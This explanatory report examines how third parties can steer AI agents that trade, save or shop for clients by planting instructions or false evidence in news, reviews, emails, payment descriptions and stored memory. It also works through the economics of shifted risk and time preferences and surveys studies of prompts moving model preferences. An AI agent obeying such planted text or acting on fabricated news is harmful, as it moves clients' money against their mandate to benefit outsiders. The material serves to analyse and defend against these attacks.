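# How third parties can steer AI agents' financial and planning decisions through the content the agents read

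## What a financial agent reads, and who can write to it

A delegated agent is an AI system that recommends or carries out financial, savings or purchasing decisions for a client, the person or organisation whose money is at stake. Most such agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text, connected to tools for looking things up and placing orders. The client sets a mandate that covers goals, a time horizon, an acceptable level of risk, a budget and limits. Much of what the agent reads comes from third parties who have no part in that mandate, and some of them would profit if the agent decided differently. Steering means using the content the agent reads to move its decision away from what the mandate implies and in a third party's favour.

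People used planted text to influence investors long before AI agents existed. In 2000, a fake press release cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) replays this case on current models. In 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). A human supervising a trading desk had those three minutes to doubt the report, but an agent with authority to trade may already have acted on it by then.

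### One decision, from mandate to order

Suppose a 58-year-old woman puts $50,000 into an account for an agent to manage. She tells the agent that she will need the money in six years to pay off her mortgage, that she cannot afford to lose more than a tenth of it, and that the agent may buy shares and bond funds.

The agent first gathers its context, which is the text and data the model reads before it decides. This includes the client's instructions, the developer's standing instructions, account balances, market prices, headlines, search results and any notes saved from earlier sessions. The model uses this material to choose an action. Ordinary software then turns the action into an order, and at some brokers the client has to approve the order before it reaches the market.

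For a trading agent, Wang and Saxena write the whole process as a function:

π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl)

Here m is the day's market data, which includes prices, trading volume and indicators calculated from them. The text x comes from news, social media, company fundamentals and sometimes analysts' commentary. On the right-hand side, α is the action (buy, sell or hold), q is the number of shares, and tp and sl are the prices at which the agent will take a profit or cut a loss. The client's goals are part of the trading policy π, which in practice is largely a set of written instructions that the model reads alongside x. An outsider who can add a few sentences to x may therefore change the order without altering the policy, the model or the price data.

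Savings and shopping agents work in much the same way, but they read about accounts, loans or products instead of companies, and they output a transfer or a purchase.

### What clients can use in late 2026

Of the 14 US retail brokers that Inskip (2026) tested for *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, seven now run their own connections that give AI agents access to customer accounts, all launched in 2026. These connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, originally from Anthropic, for connecting AI applications to outside services. The broker runs an MCP server, which offers the agent a defined set of actions, such as reading a portfolio or drafting an order. MCP governs how data reaches the agent but does not verify that the content, such as a news headline, is true.

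Robinhood has deployed agents on the largest scale. In May it let customers connect outside agents to a dedicated trading account. In late September, according to Roberts (2026) in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, it announced built-in agents for all of its roughly 29 million customers, running on a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Inskip found the built-in version still rolling out in early November. Roberts also reports that more than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents, and that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 transactions a day for each account, so the figure probably includes requests for data as well as trades. The number of accounts is also a poor guide to how much money is involved. When the count stood at 70,000, The Information reported that customers were mostly experimenting,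 and that some used the agent for research rather than trades.

How much an agent can do alone varies a good deal:

- Interactive Brokers has the agent draft an instruction that the client submits. Since October some clients can also let it trade without approving each order, inside a separately funded "AI Partition". According to Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, they qualify by first approving at least ten AI-drafted trades of $100 or more over two weeks.
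- Robinhood confines the agent's trades to its own account. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises trade approvals as on by default, which Inskip found to hold for the built-in agents and not for outside agents that customers connect themselves.
- Public asks the client to confirm a strategy once. After that, the terms of Public provide for no warning before a transaction and no way to reverse one.
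- TradeStation requires the client's confirmation on every order. Webull does so on its hosted server, though its locally installed tools can still trade directly.

Agents that spend money are also becoming more common. Robinhood (2026) launched a virtual credit card for agents alongside its trading product, with a spending limit and optional approval of each purchase. Its suggested uses include booking restaurants, buying trainers when the price drops, and filling a small business's order list. General-purpose assistants are moving in the same direction. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* names Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, and quotes a security expert who says such assistants read email, order goods and pay bills, but who does not trust any of them with his own accounts.

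### Where outsiders' text comes in

Asking who can write to each source a financial agent reads is more useful than picturing the agent consulting "the market" or "the web", as a client might.

| What the agent reads | What it uses this for | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| News and social posts | Explaining price moves, finding things to buy | Anyone with an account on a social platform or investor forum; anyone who can get a release onto a wire service |
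| Market-data and research tools | Prices, indicators, sentiment scores | The data firm, its suppliers, and anyone who can tamper with either |
| Seller pages and reviews | Comparing products and prices | The seller, paid promoters, reviewers |
| Emails, invoices and uploaded documents | Paying bills, summarising reports | Anyone who has the client's address or whose document the client passes on |
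| Payment descriptions | Sorting spending, recognising regular bills | Whoever sends or requests the payment |
| Stored memory | Carrying the client's profile and past decisions forward | The agent, which may save things it read elsewhere; anyone with access to the store |

News and social posts are the easiest of these to reach. Wang and Saxena deliberately assume a weak attacker who can only post in public, does not know which model the agent runs on, cannot alter its code, and has no capital or broker. This assumption fits how brokers encourage clients to use their agents. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests asking the agent to weigh news and "social sentiment" on a stock, or to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies. Such companies are a troubling case because so little is written about them that one post can make up a large share of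 what the agent finds, and because modest buying can move their share price.

Specialist data is harder for third parties to write to, and an agent may trust it more for that reason. Roberts reports that Robinhood's built-in agents come with free trial access to providers such as Unusual Whales and Token Terminal. Even an honest provider can pass on other people's influence. If it computes a sentiment score from social posts, the people who wrote the posts help set the score, and the agent receives the score without the posts.

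Shopping agents depend on what sellers write, almost by design. Robinhood, for example, suggests asking its agent for a dog toy that has a five-star rating and costs no more than $30. A client who makes that request relies on whoever writes the reviews to judge the toy's quality, and sets only the budget.

Documents and messages reach the agent because the client or the client's firm wants it to read them. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists emails, customer feedback forms, third-party market reports and uploaded documents as places where an attacker could hide instructions. Payment descriptions are a smaller opening, because the sender writes them and an assistant that sorts the client's transactions will read them. Memory lasts longer than these other sources. A false headline may drop out of the feed the next day, but a saved note that the client "is comfortable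 with large losses" could affect every later decision, even after everyone has forgotten where the note came from.

Few financial agents are designed to check what they read. None of the 15 academic trading systems that Wang and Saxena reviewed both verifies who produced a piece of news and looks for confirmation from other sources before acting.

### Planted instructions and planted evidence

One way outsiders can steer an agent is prompt injection, which means placing text in the context that the model treats as an instruction, although it comes from someone with no authority to instruct it. This is possible because, as FINOS explains, language models do not strictly separate instructions from data. An injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when it sits in a web page, email or document that the agent later reads. Indirect injection is the kind that matters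 for steering, since the client is usually the only person talking to the agent.

In information injection, an outsider supplies false or slanted evidence without any instruction, and the agent errs while following its own rules. A trading agent that is supposed to sell on bad news will sell on invented bad news. Wang and Saxena argue that a filter looking only at the content cannot distinguish a fabricated report of a chief executive's arrest from a genuine early one, because the two can be identical. In their experiments, fabricated news changed trading decisions far more often than planted instructions did.

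### Who gains

Investors with a position in a security have an obvious motive to steer agents. Someone who owns a thinly traded share gains if agents buy it before he sells. A short seller, who borrows shares and sells them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, gains if agents sell. Wang and Saxena describe a trader who sells short, lets false bad news reach the agents, and buys back after they have sold. This doesn't require access to any client's account. Many agents read the same feeds and respond alike, so one post can influence all of them at once.

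Sellers of financial products can profit from influencing how the agent sees the client, as well as how it sees the product. A firm selling a high-fee, high-risk fund benefits if the agent treats the client as willing to take risks. A firm selling a savings plan that locks money away for 20 years benefits if the agent treats her as patient, while a lender offering instant credit benefits if the agent treats her as impatient. A supplier of ordinary goods may want its own products to look better or a rival's to look unreliable. Fraudsters want the agent to choose a worthless investment or a shop that will never deliver.

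Much of this is close to advertising, which is legal and which people tolerate every day. A seller who describes a product favourably has not necessarily steered anyone, and an agent that buys the product because it suits the client has done its job. The content becomes a problem when it moves the agent's decision away from the client's mandate.

### Theft, error and conflict of interest

Brokers have largely guarded against theft, in which money goes somewhere the client never agreed to send it. Inskip ranked only connections that don't let an agent withdraw or transfer money, though she notes that Public's disclosure for its own automated agents lists transfers among their capabilities. Blocking withdrawals does not prevent steering, because the client's money leaves through an ordinary purchase at the market price.

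Models also make bad financial decisions when nobody has planted content to mislead them. Inskip asked Claude for an options trade on an oil fund that she expected to reach $140 within two weeks. The trade was a bull call spread, which combines buying the right to purchase at one price with selling the right to purchase at a higher price. Claude preferred the later of two expiry dates, partly because it gave an extra week for the same cost. But the extra week was a disadvantage for this trade. If the fund had reached $140 on 13 August, the later spread would have been worth about $6.30 a share and the earlier one about $8.30. Claude gave this mistaken reasoning in the same confident tone as the parts it got right.

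The firm providing the agent may also have interests of its own. When Public launched its AI brokerage, it hoped the features would bring more users and more trades, according to Axios' *Public launches AI-powered brokerage* (2025). Almost half of the conversations with its earlier research assistant had led to a transaction within 24 hours. A broker that earns more when clients trade more has a reason to build an agent that trades often. This conflict of interest is serious, but the client knows who the firm is and the firm answers to a regulator, neither of which is true of someone posting on a forum under a false name.

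All of these can end in the same bad trade, so it is hard to tell afterwards which one occurred. Their remedies differ, however. A better model should make fewer errors in options arithmetic, but it may still accept convincing disinformation as true.

### Why a steered decision is hard to notice

A steered trade is harder for a client to notice than a stolen payment, which appears on her statement as a line she does not recognise. The agent she authorised places the trade from the account she funded, in a share that anyone may buy, and usually gives a sensible-looking reason. Robinhood offers to have its support team compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what it did. That should catch an order outside the customer's instructions, but it may miss one that an outsider wanted and that falls within them.

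Steering is also hard to detect from investment results. Suppose the mandate of the woman with the mortgage implies holding 20% in shares, and slanted content moves the agent to 40%. Assume that shares beat bonds by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The extra shares then add 1 point to her expected annual return and 3.2 points of year-to-year variation. If the gap between shares and bonds follows a normal distribution, she does better than she would have under her mandate in about 62% of years, and in those years she would have no complaint. In a bad year she would see that other shareholders had lost money too, and would probably blame the market.

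Experimenters can test whether planted text changed an agent's decision by running the agent on the same data with and without the text. A client sees only one run, so they can't make this comparison.

She can still ask whether the decision fits her. Suitability is the legal requirement that financial advice fit the client's goals, circumstances, knowledge and ability to bear loss. It distinguishes how much risk people are willing to take from how much they can afford, their risk capacity. If share prices fell by 30% and her bonds held steady, she would lose $3,000 with 20% in shares and $6,000 with 40%. The $6,000 loss is more than the tenth of her savings that she said she could spare. The larger holding is therefore wrong for her even in years when it makes money, and she can tell that without knowing who wrote what the agent read. It is less clear whether anyone at the broker has a duty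 to check this. According to Roberts, Robinhood's position is that hosting an agent does not amount to giving financial advice.

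## How a shift in risk or patience changes a decision

A steered portfolio does better in some years and worse in others, so calculating the cost of steering requires averaging over good and bad years. Economists have a standard calculation for this in investment, and another for choices between money now and money later. Only some of the inputs to each calculation describe the client.

### The share of wealth to put at risk

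Take a client who splits her savings between a safe asset and a fund of shares. Let w be the fraction in shares, r the safe return, μ the expected return on shares, and σ their volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the yearly return. Her risk aversion, γ, measures how much expected return she would give up to avoid uncertainty. The certainty equivalent of a portfolio is the sure return that she values as highly as the uncertain one. Elm Wealth (2025), an investment firm, calculates it as the expected return minus half of γ times the portfolio's variance, which for this client gives:

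V(w) = r + w(μ − r) − ½γσ²w²

The reward for holding more shares grows in proportion to w, but the penalty grows with its square, so beyond some point extra shares make her worse off. Setting the slope of V to zero gives the best share:

w* = (μ − r)/(γσ²)

Econ-ARK's *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* derives the same formula, as a close approximation, from models that Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson published in 1969. Subtracting V(w) from V(w*) gives the yearly cost of holding any other share:

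Loss = ½γσ²(w − w*)²

Suppose shares return 5 percentage points a year more than the safe asset, with a volatility of 18%, and the client's γ is 4. Egan, MacKay and Yang (2021) estimated an average close to this from American workplace retirement plans in *What Drives Variation in Investor Portfolios?*. The best allocation for her is 0.05/(4 × 0.0324), or about 39% of her wealth in shares. If something the agent reads leads it to act as though γ were 2, it puts 77% in shares instead. Her own γ is still 4, so for her the change is equivalent to losing about 0.96% of her wealth a year, or $480 on an account of $50,000.

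This loss is everything she stood to gain from owning shares. With 39% in shares, her certainty equivalent is 0.96 points above the safe return. With 77%, the penalty for risk cancels the entire excess return, so she would do as well with no shares. Whenever steering doubles the right share, the investor loses the whole gain, which is half the right share times the excess return. For the woman with the mortgage, whose right share was 20%, doubling it costs 0.5% a year, or $250.

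Smaller errors cost much less, because the formula squares the distance from the right allocation. Putting ten percentage points too much in stocks costs the client with a γ of 4 about $32 a year on $50,000. Someone who shifted thousands of agents by ten points each could push a lot of money into a stock without costing any one client enough to make her complain.

People also lose money to their own mistaken beliefs. According to Egan and colleagues, if the differences between investors' beliefs are distortions, they cost the median investor 0.17 percentage points a year and the average investor 0.72. In this example, an agent that chooses twice the right share causes a larger loss than that.

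### Different causes, same trade

An outsider can get the agent to put 77% in shares without changing its estimate of the client's risk aversion, γ, which stays at 4. False reports that shares will beat the safe asset by 10 percentage points instead of 5 have this effect, as does a falsified price history that makes volatility look like 12.7% instead of 18%. Cutting volatility by about 29% is enough because the formula divides by the square of volatility, which falls by half.

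| What the agent has wrong | Excess return it expects | Volatility it expects | γ it applies | Share it buys | Portfolio volatility it forecasts | Cut in its share if the fund adds a 1-point fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 18% | 4 | 39% | 6.9% | 7.7 points |
| Risk aversion | 5% | 18% | 2 | 77% | 13.9% | 15.4 points |
| Expected return | 10% | 18% | 4 | 77% | 13.9% | 7.7 points |
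| Volatility | 5% | 12.7% | 4 | 77% | 9.8% | 15.4 points |

The client loses 0.96% a year in all three steered cases, because neither she nor the market has actually changed. Someone who sees only the order cannot tell which input was wrong.

Economists have this problem when they study people, because the same observed choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, as Manski (2004) points out in *Measuring Expectations*. An investor may hold few shares because she is cautious or pessimistic or, as Egan and colleagues add, because the share funds offered to her are expensive. They estimate that staff at the truck maker Rivian and the sweet maker Jelly Belly had nearly the same risk aversion in 2019, at 3.5 and 3.3. But Rivian's staff expected a return of 8.09% from a Vanguard fund of large American companies, while Jelly Belly's expected 4.45%. Across all the plans they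 studied, differences in beliefs accounted for twice as much of the variation in holdings as differences in risk aversion did.

To separate investors' beliefs about returns from their risk aversion, γ, Egan and colleagues used fund fees. A higher fee lowers the return by a known amount, and the size of the investor's reaction depends on γ. The last column of the table shows how the agent reacts to a fee. An agent that is too optimistic about returns reacts just as an unsteered one would, while an agent with a lowered γ reacts twice as strongly. An agent that underestimates volatility also reacts twice as strongly, so the method can't distinguish it from one with a lowered γ. The method has the same weakness with people. When investors disagree about risk, the disagreement appears in the estimates as a difference in risk-adjusted expected returns.

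The agent's forecasts are another clue. An agent misled about volatility expects its portfolio to vary by 9.8% a year, when the true figure is 13.9%. A broker that stored each forecast with the order could check it against independent data. The check would help only if the agent acted on the forecast it stated, which is hard to guarantee with a language model.

Watching the agent for longer does not fully solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's behaviour alone does not uniquely determine what it wants and how it plans. Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough either, so the observer has to assume something about what the agent should want. For a delegated agent, the client's mandate is the obvious source of that assumption.

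Confusing beliefs with preferences can also make an error outlast the false belief that caused it. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) presents an automated adviser that learns a client's risk aversion from the portfolios she picks. It treats the market's behaviour as known and assumes that her mistakes average out. If she picks a risky portfolio because she read a false forecast, such a system would record her as tolerant of risk, and it could keep investing that way after she learns the forecast was false.

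Human investors have some protection from false forecasts because they react weakly to forecasts. NBER's *How Strongly Do Expectations about Returns Affect Portfolio Choice?* (2019) summarises a survey of Vanguard customers, who raised their share of equities by only about 0.7 points for each extra point of return they expected. The formula in the example above gives an increase of 7.7 points. A planted story that adds two points to the expected return would therefore raise the average customer's equity share by about 1.4 points, and that of an investor who strictly follows the formula by about 15. Automated advisers are closer to the formula than most people are, since it comes from mean-variance optimisation, which Alsabah and colleagues describe as the most popular framework for such advisers. Agents built on language models could fall anywhere between the average customer and the formula.

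### Money now and money later

A discount factor is the value today of one unit of benefit received one period later. People more often quote the discount rate d, where the yearly factor is 1/(1 + d), so a higher rate means less patience. Suppose a procurement agent is choosing between two machines, and the better one costs $6,000 more but saves $1,200 a year for ten years. The savings are worth this much today:

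1,200/(1 + d) + 1,200/(1 + d)² + … + 1,200/(1 + d)¹⁰

At a discount rate of 4%, the discounted savings total about $9,730, so the agent should buy the better machine. At 20% they total about $5,030, so it should buy the cheaper one. The choice reverses just above 15%. Most of the difference between the totals comes from the later years. The tenth year's saving, for example, counts for $811 at 4% and $194 at 20%.

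The seller of the cheaper machine can benefit from making the agent impatient, but changing the agent's beliefs works just as well. An agent that discounts at 4% and expects savings of only $620 a year values those savings at the same $5,030. If it expects the full $1,200 a year but thinks the more expensive machine will wear out after five years, it values the savings at about $5,340 and still refuses to buy that machine.

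Changing the agent's time horizon can also change its answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) defines the time horizon as the future moment at which the decision-maker assesses the outcome, and distinguishes it from how much the decision-maker minds waiting. An agent that counts only the first four years finds $4,800 of savings and rejects the better machine, even if it does not discount the future.

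An agent may refuse the better machine without having been steered, because many firms deliberately set high discount rates. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) collected the rates that large companies mention to analysts and found that they average 3 percentage points above the cost of capital. A company that pays 13% for its capital and requires 16% from its projects would turn the machine down, although the savings are worth about $6,510 at 13%. Because most firms change their rate less than once every five years, the rate is easy to write into a procurement agent's mandate and to check afterwards. A seller can therefore distort the estimated savings more easily than the rate.

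Households rarely have a written discount rate, and their decisions run for longer. Someone who saves $500 a month at 5% a year, compounded monthly, has about $416,000 after 30 years. If her agent is swayed by offers to spend now and delays the plan by five years, she has about $298,000 on the same date. The $30,000 she didn't deposit in those five years would have grown to the missing $118,000. Whether the delay was a mistake depends on her own patience, since she had that $30,000 to spend when she was younger.

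Too much patience can also be harmful, and some models may already lean towards too much saving. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Financial Advice* that advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fitted a yearly discount factor of 1.034, which puts more weight on spending next year than on the same spending today.

### Preferences, beliefs, options and the mandate

The examples so far have mostly changed either the agent's preferences (γ and the discount rate) or its beliefs about returns, volatility and savings. In *Persuasion*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) divide theories of human persuasion similarly. They describe an experiment in which a South African lender varied its letters to customers. Adding a photograph of an attractive woman raised borrowing about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points, though the photograph gave no information about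 the loan. Showing one example loan instead of several had a similar effect. That change might have affected what readers noticed or believed, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow accept that the line between beliefs and preferences is often blurred.

The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy. An agent should change its beliefs when real news arrives, and one that ignored all news to stay safe would serve its client badly. In simple models, extra information cannot make a rational reader worse off on average if the reader allows for the sender's motives, but real readers often don't. DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite evidence that small investors took "buy" recommendations at face value even from analysts whose employers did business with the company, while large investors ignored those recommendations. But a stranger's text gives the agent no comparable reason to change γ, because the client's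 tolerance for risk is a fact about her and a forum post contains no evidence about it.

An outsider can also change which options the agent compares, without changing any preferences or beliefs. Suppose the client who should hold 39% in shares has an agent that finds only a cash account and two funds, one with 60% in shares and one with 90%. The agent correctly picks the 60% fund, so a check of its reasoning would find no mistake, but she loses about 0.3% a year because a better fund never appeared in the search results.

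The remaining target is the stated mandate. Unlike the agent's preferences, the client wrote or agreed to the mandate, so someone can compare the agent's copy with the original. The mandate can also set firm limits. The woman with the mortgage has a one-tenth limit on losses. If her broker plans for a 30% fall in share prices, that limit caps her holding in shares at 33%. Content that would otherwise have doubled her holding to 40% could then raise it only to 33%, and her yearly loss would fall from $250 to about $110. Deleting the limit from the record would remove this protection without changing γ or the agent's view of the market.

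The wording of a client's request affects the model's advice even when no outsider interferes, and a vague request leaves more for the model to fill in. When Choukhmane and colleagues replaced requests written by ordinary people with a structured one that contained full financial details, the discount factor that best fitted the advice fell from 1.034 to 0.990.

### Where the arithmetic fails

According to Econ-ARK, the share formula makes the strong assumptions that the client earns no wages, faces no risk outside her investments, and receives lognormal returns. Leaving out wages can greatly change the answer, because a steady salary works like a large holding of safe assets and lets a worker own more shares. GPT-5.2's advice put about 65% in shares on average. Choukhmane and colleagues used a model with wages and pensions, a 6.4% excess return and 20% volatility, and inferred a risk aversion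 (γ) of 5.3. The simple formula gives about 2.5 for the same returns and the same 65%. A researcher who ignored wages would therefore mistake fairly cautious advice for bold advice.

The formula also does not include the mortgage date. If returns in different years are independent and γ stays constant, it gives the same share for six years as for thirty. The client's deadline and her capacity for loss have to enter as separate limits.

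γ is also less fixed and harder to measure than the examples suggest. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (2019) treats a client's risk aversion as changing over time and cites studies in which richer people accept proportionally more risk, so a change in γ can reflect a real change in the client. Alsabah and colleagues describe an experiment in which six standard questionnaires gave the same investors scores that barely agreed. If the client's γ could be 3 or 4, her right share could be 51% or 39%, and it would be hard to prove that an agent holding 50% had been steered.

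The agent also has to estimate μ and σ, and its confidence in those estimates affects how much it invests. In *The Robust Merton Problem of an Ambiguity Averse Investor* (2015), doubt about expected returns shrinks the investor's positions just as higher risk aversion would. Content that makes the agent more confident without changing its estimates could therefore raise its holdings and look like a change in preferences.

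The loss formula is least reliable for the small, thinly traded companies that promoters like best. It uses variance to measure risk, which misses the small chance of losing nearly everything, and it assumes that the client buys at a fair price. Suppose an agent puts 5% of a $50,000 account into a stock that promoters have pushed to 50% above its real value. When the price falls back, the client loses about $830, more than the $480 that a full year at double the right allocation would have cost her.

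## Whether context can move a model's risk and time preferences

Outside text can make an agent apply the wrong risk aversion or discount rate only if words change how a language model weighs risk and delay. Researchers have tested this by giving models the kinds of choices economists give people, and the results depend heavily on the model, the task and the wording.

### How to measure a model's preferences

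The simplest test of risk preference is a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) or a sure 5 to 15 tokens. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average. If a model starts choosing the sure amount at 8 tokens, then 8 is its certainty equivalent, and its risk premium is the 20% by which 8 falls short of the average. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers asked each one 50 times.

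Tests of patience work in a similar way. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) gave models eight choices between an earlier and a later payment, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. The model named the first question where it chose the later payment, and the researchers converted that answer into a discount factor.

These tests state the odds and the dates, so a false belief about the market cannot explain a model's answers. But they are artificial, and a model that calculates averages in a textbook gamble may behave differently when making decisions about someone's pension. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore also used vignettes, short realistic stories that contain the same kind of gamble.

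Another approach is to have the model rate how dangerous the situation is. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models and 100 people fly a simulated drone, triage patients and manage a portfolio. Each model and person also rated the danger from 0 to 100, which let the researchers compare how boldly participants acted at the same danger rating.

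Choukhmane and colleagues inferred a model's risk and time preferences from its financial advice. They had roughly 1,000 Americans write requests for advice, then simulated people who followed the model's answers every year from age 22 to 89. They then looked for the γ and discount factor that would make a textbook saver build up similar wealth and hold a similar share of it in equities.

### What models do by default

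Most recent models are close to risk-neutral in simple gambles. The certainty equivalent of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, where a risk-neutral model would score about 9.5. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate the average payoff and choose the larger number, which would also explain why rewording the question hardly affects them. The researchers tried 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences, such as a notice that a financial adviser would review the answer. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6 barely changed, while that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 varied by about 0.9 tokens. However, these figures exclude the fifth of the wordings that gave the most variable results, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

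Larger sums make the leading models more cautious. In dollar gambles that paid either half or one and a half times the average, GPT-5.6 Sol's risk premium rose from zero at $10 to about 8% at $10 million. The premium rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. A client who tries out an agent with a small account could therefore find it more cautious once it manages her retirement savings.

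The investment story produced the most caution. In it, the model manages a teachers' pension fund and chooses between an investment with a guaranteed return, for instance 5.5% a year for ten years, and a risky one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2%, which averages 7%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were close to neutral in most of the other stories, were strongly risk-averse in this one, meaning they would accept a guaranteed return more than a fifth below the risky investment's average. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 stories. In one answer, it calculated that the risky investment had the higher expected return but still rejected it, because the pension fund owed fixed pensions to people who could not easily change their retirement plans.

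"Strongly averse" here is relative to risk neutrality, which few clients would want. If the fund held everything owned by the client from the previous section, whose γ is 4, she would accept any certain return above about 4.2% under the standard utility function behind the portfolio formula. A model that required a certain return close to 7% would take far too much risk for her. The caution in this vignette may therefore suit the client's situation. The vignette also shows that a few words about whose money is at stake can change the decision when the odds stay the same.

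Sun and colleagues found more consistency across tasks. Five of their six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which took the most risk in the drone task and the least in the investment task. The models also covered a much narrower range than the people did, so a very cautious or very bold client may not find a model whose default risk preferences match her own. The order could stay the same even if all the models became more cautious together, so it doesn't show that each model applies a fixed γ.

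The estimates from financial advice suggest that a model's γ varies from task to task. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated a γ of 5.3 for both GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.2, and 5.1 for Gemini 3 Flash. By contrast, the 8% premium that GPT-5.6 Sol showed at $10 million corresponds to a γ of only about 0.6 if the gamble is all the chooser owns. Someone with a γ of 5.3 would give up about 41% of the average payoff to avoid that gamble. Part of the gap may arise because the lottery question leaves out the chooser's other wealth. A person with large savings should be almost risk-neutral about $10 whatever her γ.

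The estimates of patience are harder to believe. GPT-5.2's fitted discount factor of 1.034 implies that spending at age 60 counts about 2.7 times as much as the same amount spent at 30. Gemini 3 Flash's was even higher, at 1.054. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may set high savings targets because people tend to fall short of them. The advice also relied on rules of thumb, with more than 98% of recommended retirement withdrawals at or below 4% of the person's assets. A saver who follows such a rule will look extremely patient in the estimates, even if the model has nothing like patience.

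Small models also look patient in lists of choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured discount rates below 0.005 a day, against about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth at least $87 today to the models and about $72 to the people. But patience is only useful if the model also takes deadlines into account, and for the woman who must pay off her mortgage in six years, that ability matters more than the discount rate. The researchers offered Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and told it to judge the result after one to five years. It chose the ten-year payment about half the time, although that money would arrive too late. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI got 95% to 100% of these choices right.

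### What prompts can change

Mazyaki and colleagues tested whether a single sentence could change a model's patience. They told each model to be future-oriented in one set of trials and present-oriented in another, and defined manipulability as the difference:

Manipulability = average discount factor when future-oriented − average discount factor when present-oriented

The list of choices could produce discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, so the highest possible score was 0.33. Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came near that score. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

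Models could score low without holding firmly to a preference. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, and a small Llama model from Meta gave scattered answers to the same question. All of these are older models, and their low scores are weak evidence of whether a capable model would resist. Mazyaki and colleagues treat a high score as a merit, because an assistant needs to adapt to clients with different goals. But an agent that adapts easily to its client may adapt just as easily to someone else, and the metric does not distinguish between the two.

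DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also responded to roles and circumstances. They chose earlier payments when told to imagine living through a national disaster, and later ones when told they were a finance minister. The disaster prompt changed their choices without mentioning discounting, but it was worded as a command and also told the model to forget that it was an AI.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025) conclude in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* that prompting does not work for adjusting a model's risk preference. This seems to contradict the results above, but their test was much more demanding. They chose a utility function, showed the model up to 40 choices that a person with that function would make, and checked whether it could predict that person's other choices. Extra examples did not improve its accuracy. The better of two fine-tuning methods, which change the model itself through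 further training, raised accuracy to between 85% and 98%.

Yet the same researchers found that plain instructions had large effects. They gave six models a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance, with a neutral, bold or cautious prompt. The four models below are two base models, which have learned only to continue text, and their versions trained to follow instructions. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks.

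| Model | Neutral prompt | Bold prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

The gap between the bold and cautious scores is 27.5 points for the instruction-trained Llama and 9.8 for its base version. Training a model to follow instructions therefore seems to make its apparent risk tolerance easier to change. A prompt can push such a model toward more or less risk, but Wang and colleagues could not use examples in the prompt to bring it to a chosen level of risk tolerance.

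Asking a model to simulate an emotion can also change how much risk it takes. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave a version of Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on a series of choices between a sure amount and a gamble with stated odds. Without emotional prompts, the model took almost every gamble that was worth more on average than the sure amount and refused almost every one that was worth less. When the prompt asked it to simulate fear, it nearly stopped gambling, even when the wording was mild. Anger made it accept some gambles that were worth less than the sure amount. Reasoning often strengthened the effect, because the model treated the emotion as a premise and worked out what a frightened or angry person would do.

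Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, tried to change models' risk aversion in small steps. They asked Google's Gemma-2-9B to choose between US Treasury bonds and a fund tracking the S&P 500, while telling it to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk-averse, and so on. Its preference for bonds rose in sudden jumps. GPT-5.5's choices jumped too, even when the researchers used finer steps. The instruction also worsened decisions unrelated to risk. When told strongly enough to be risk-averse, Gemma chose a $7 million project over an equally risky one worth $12 million.

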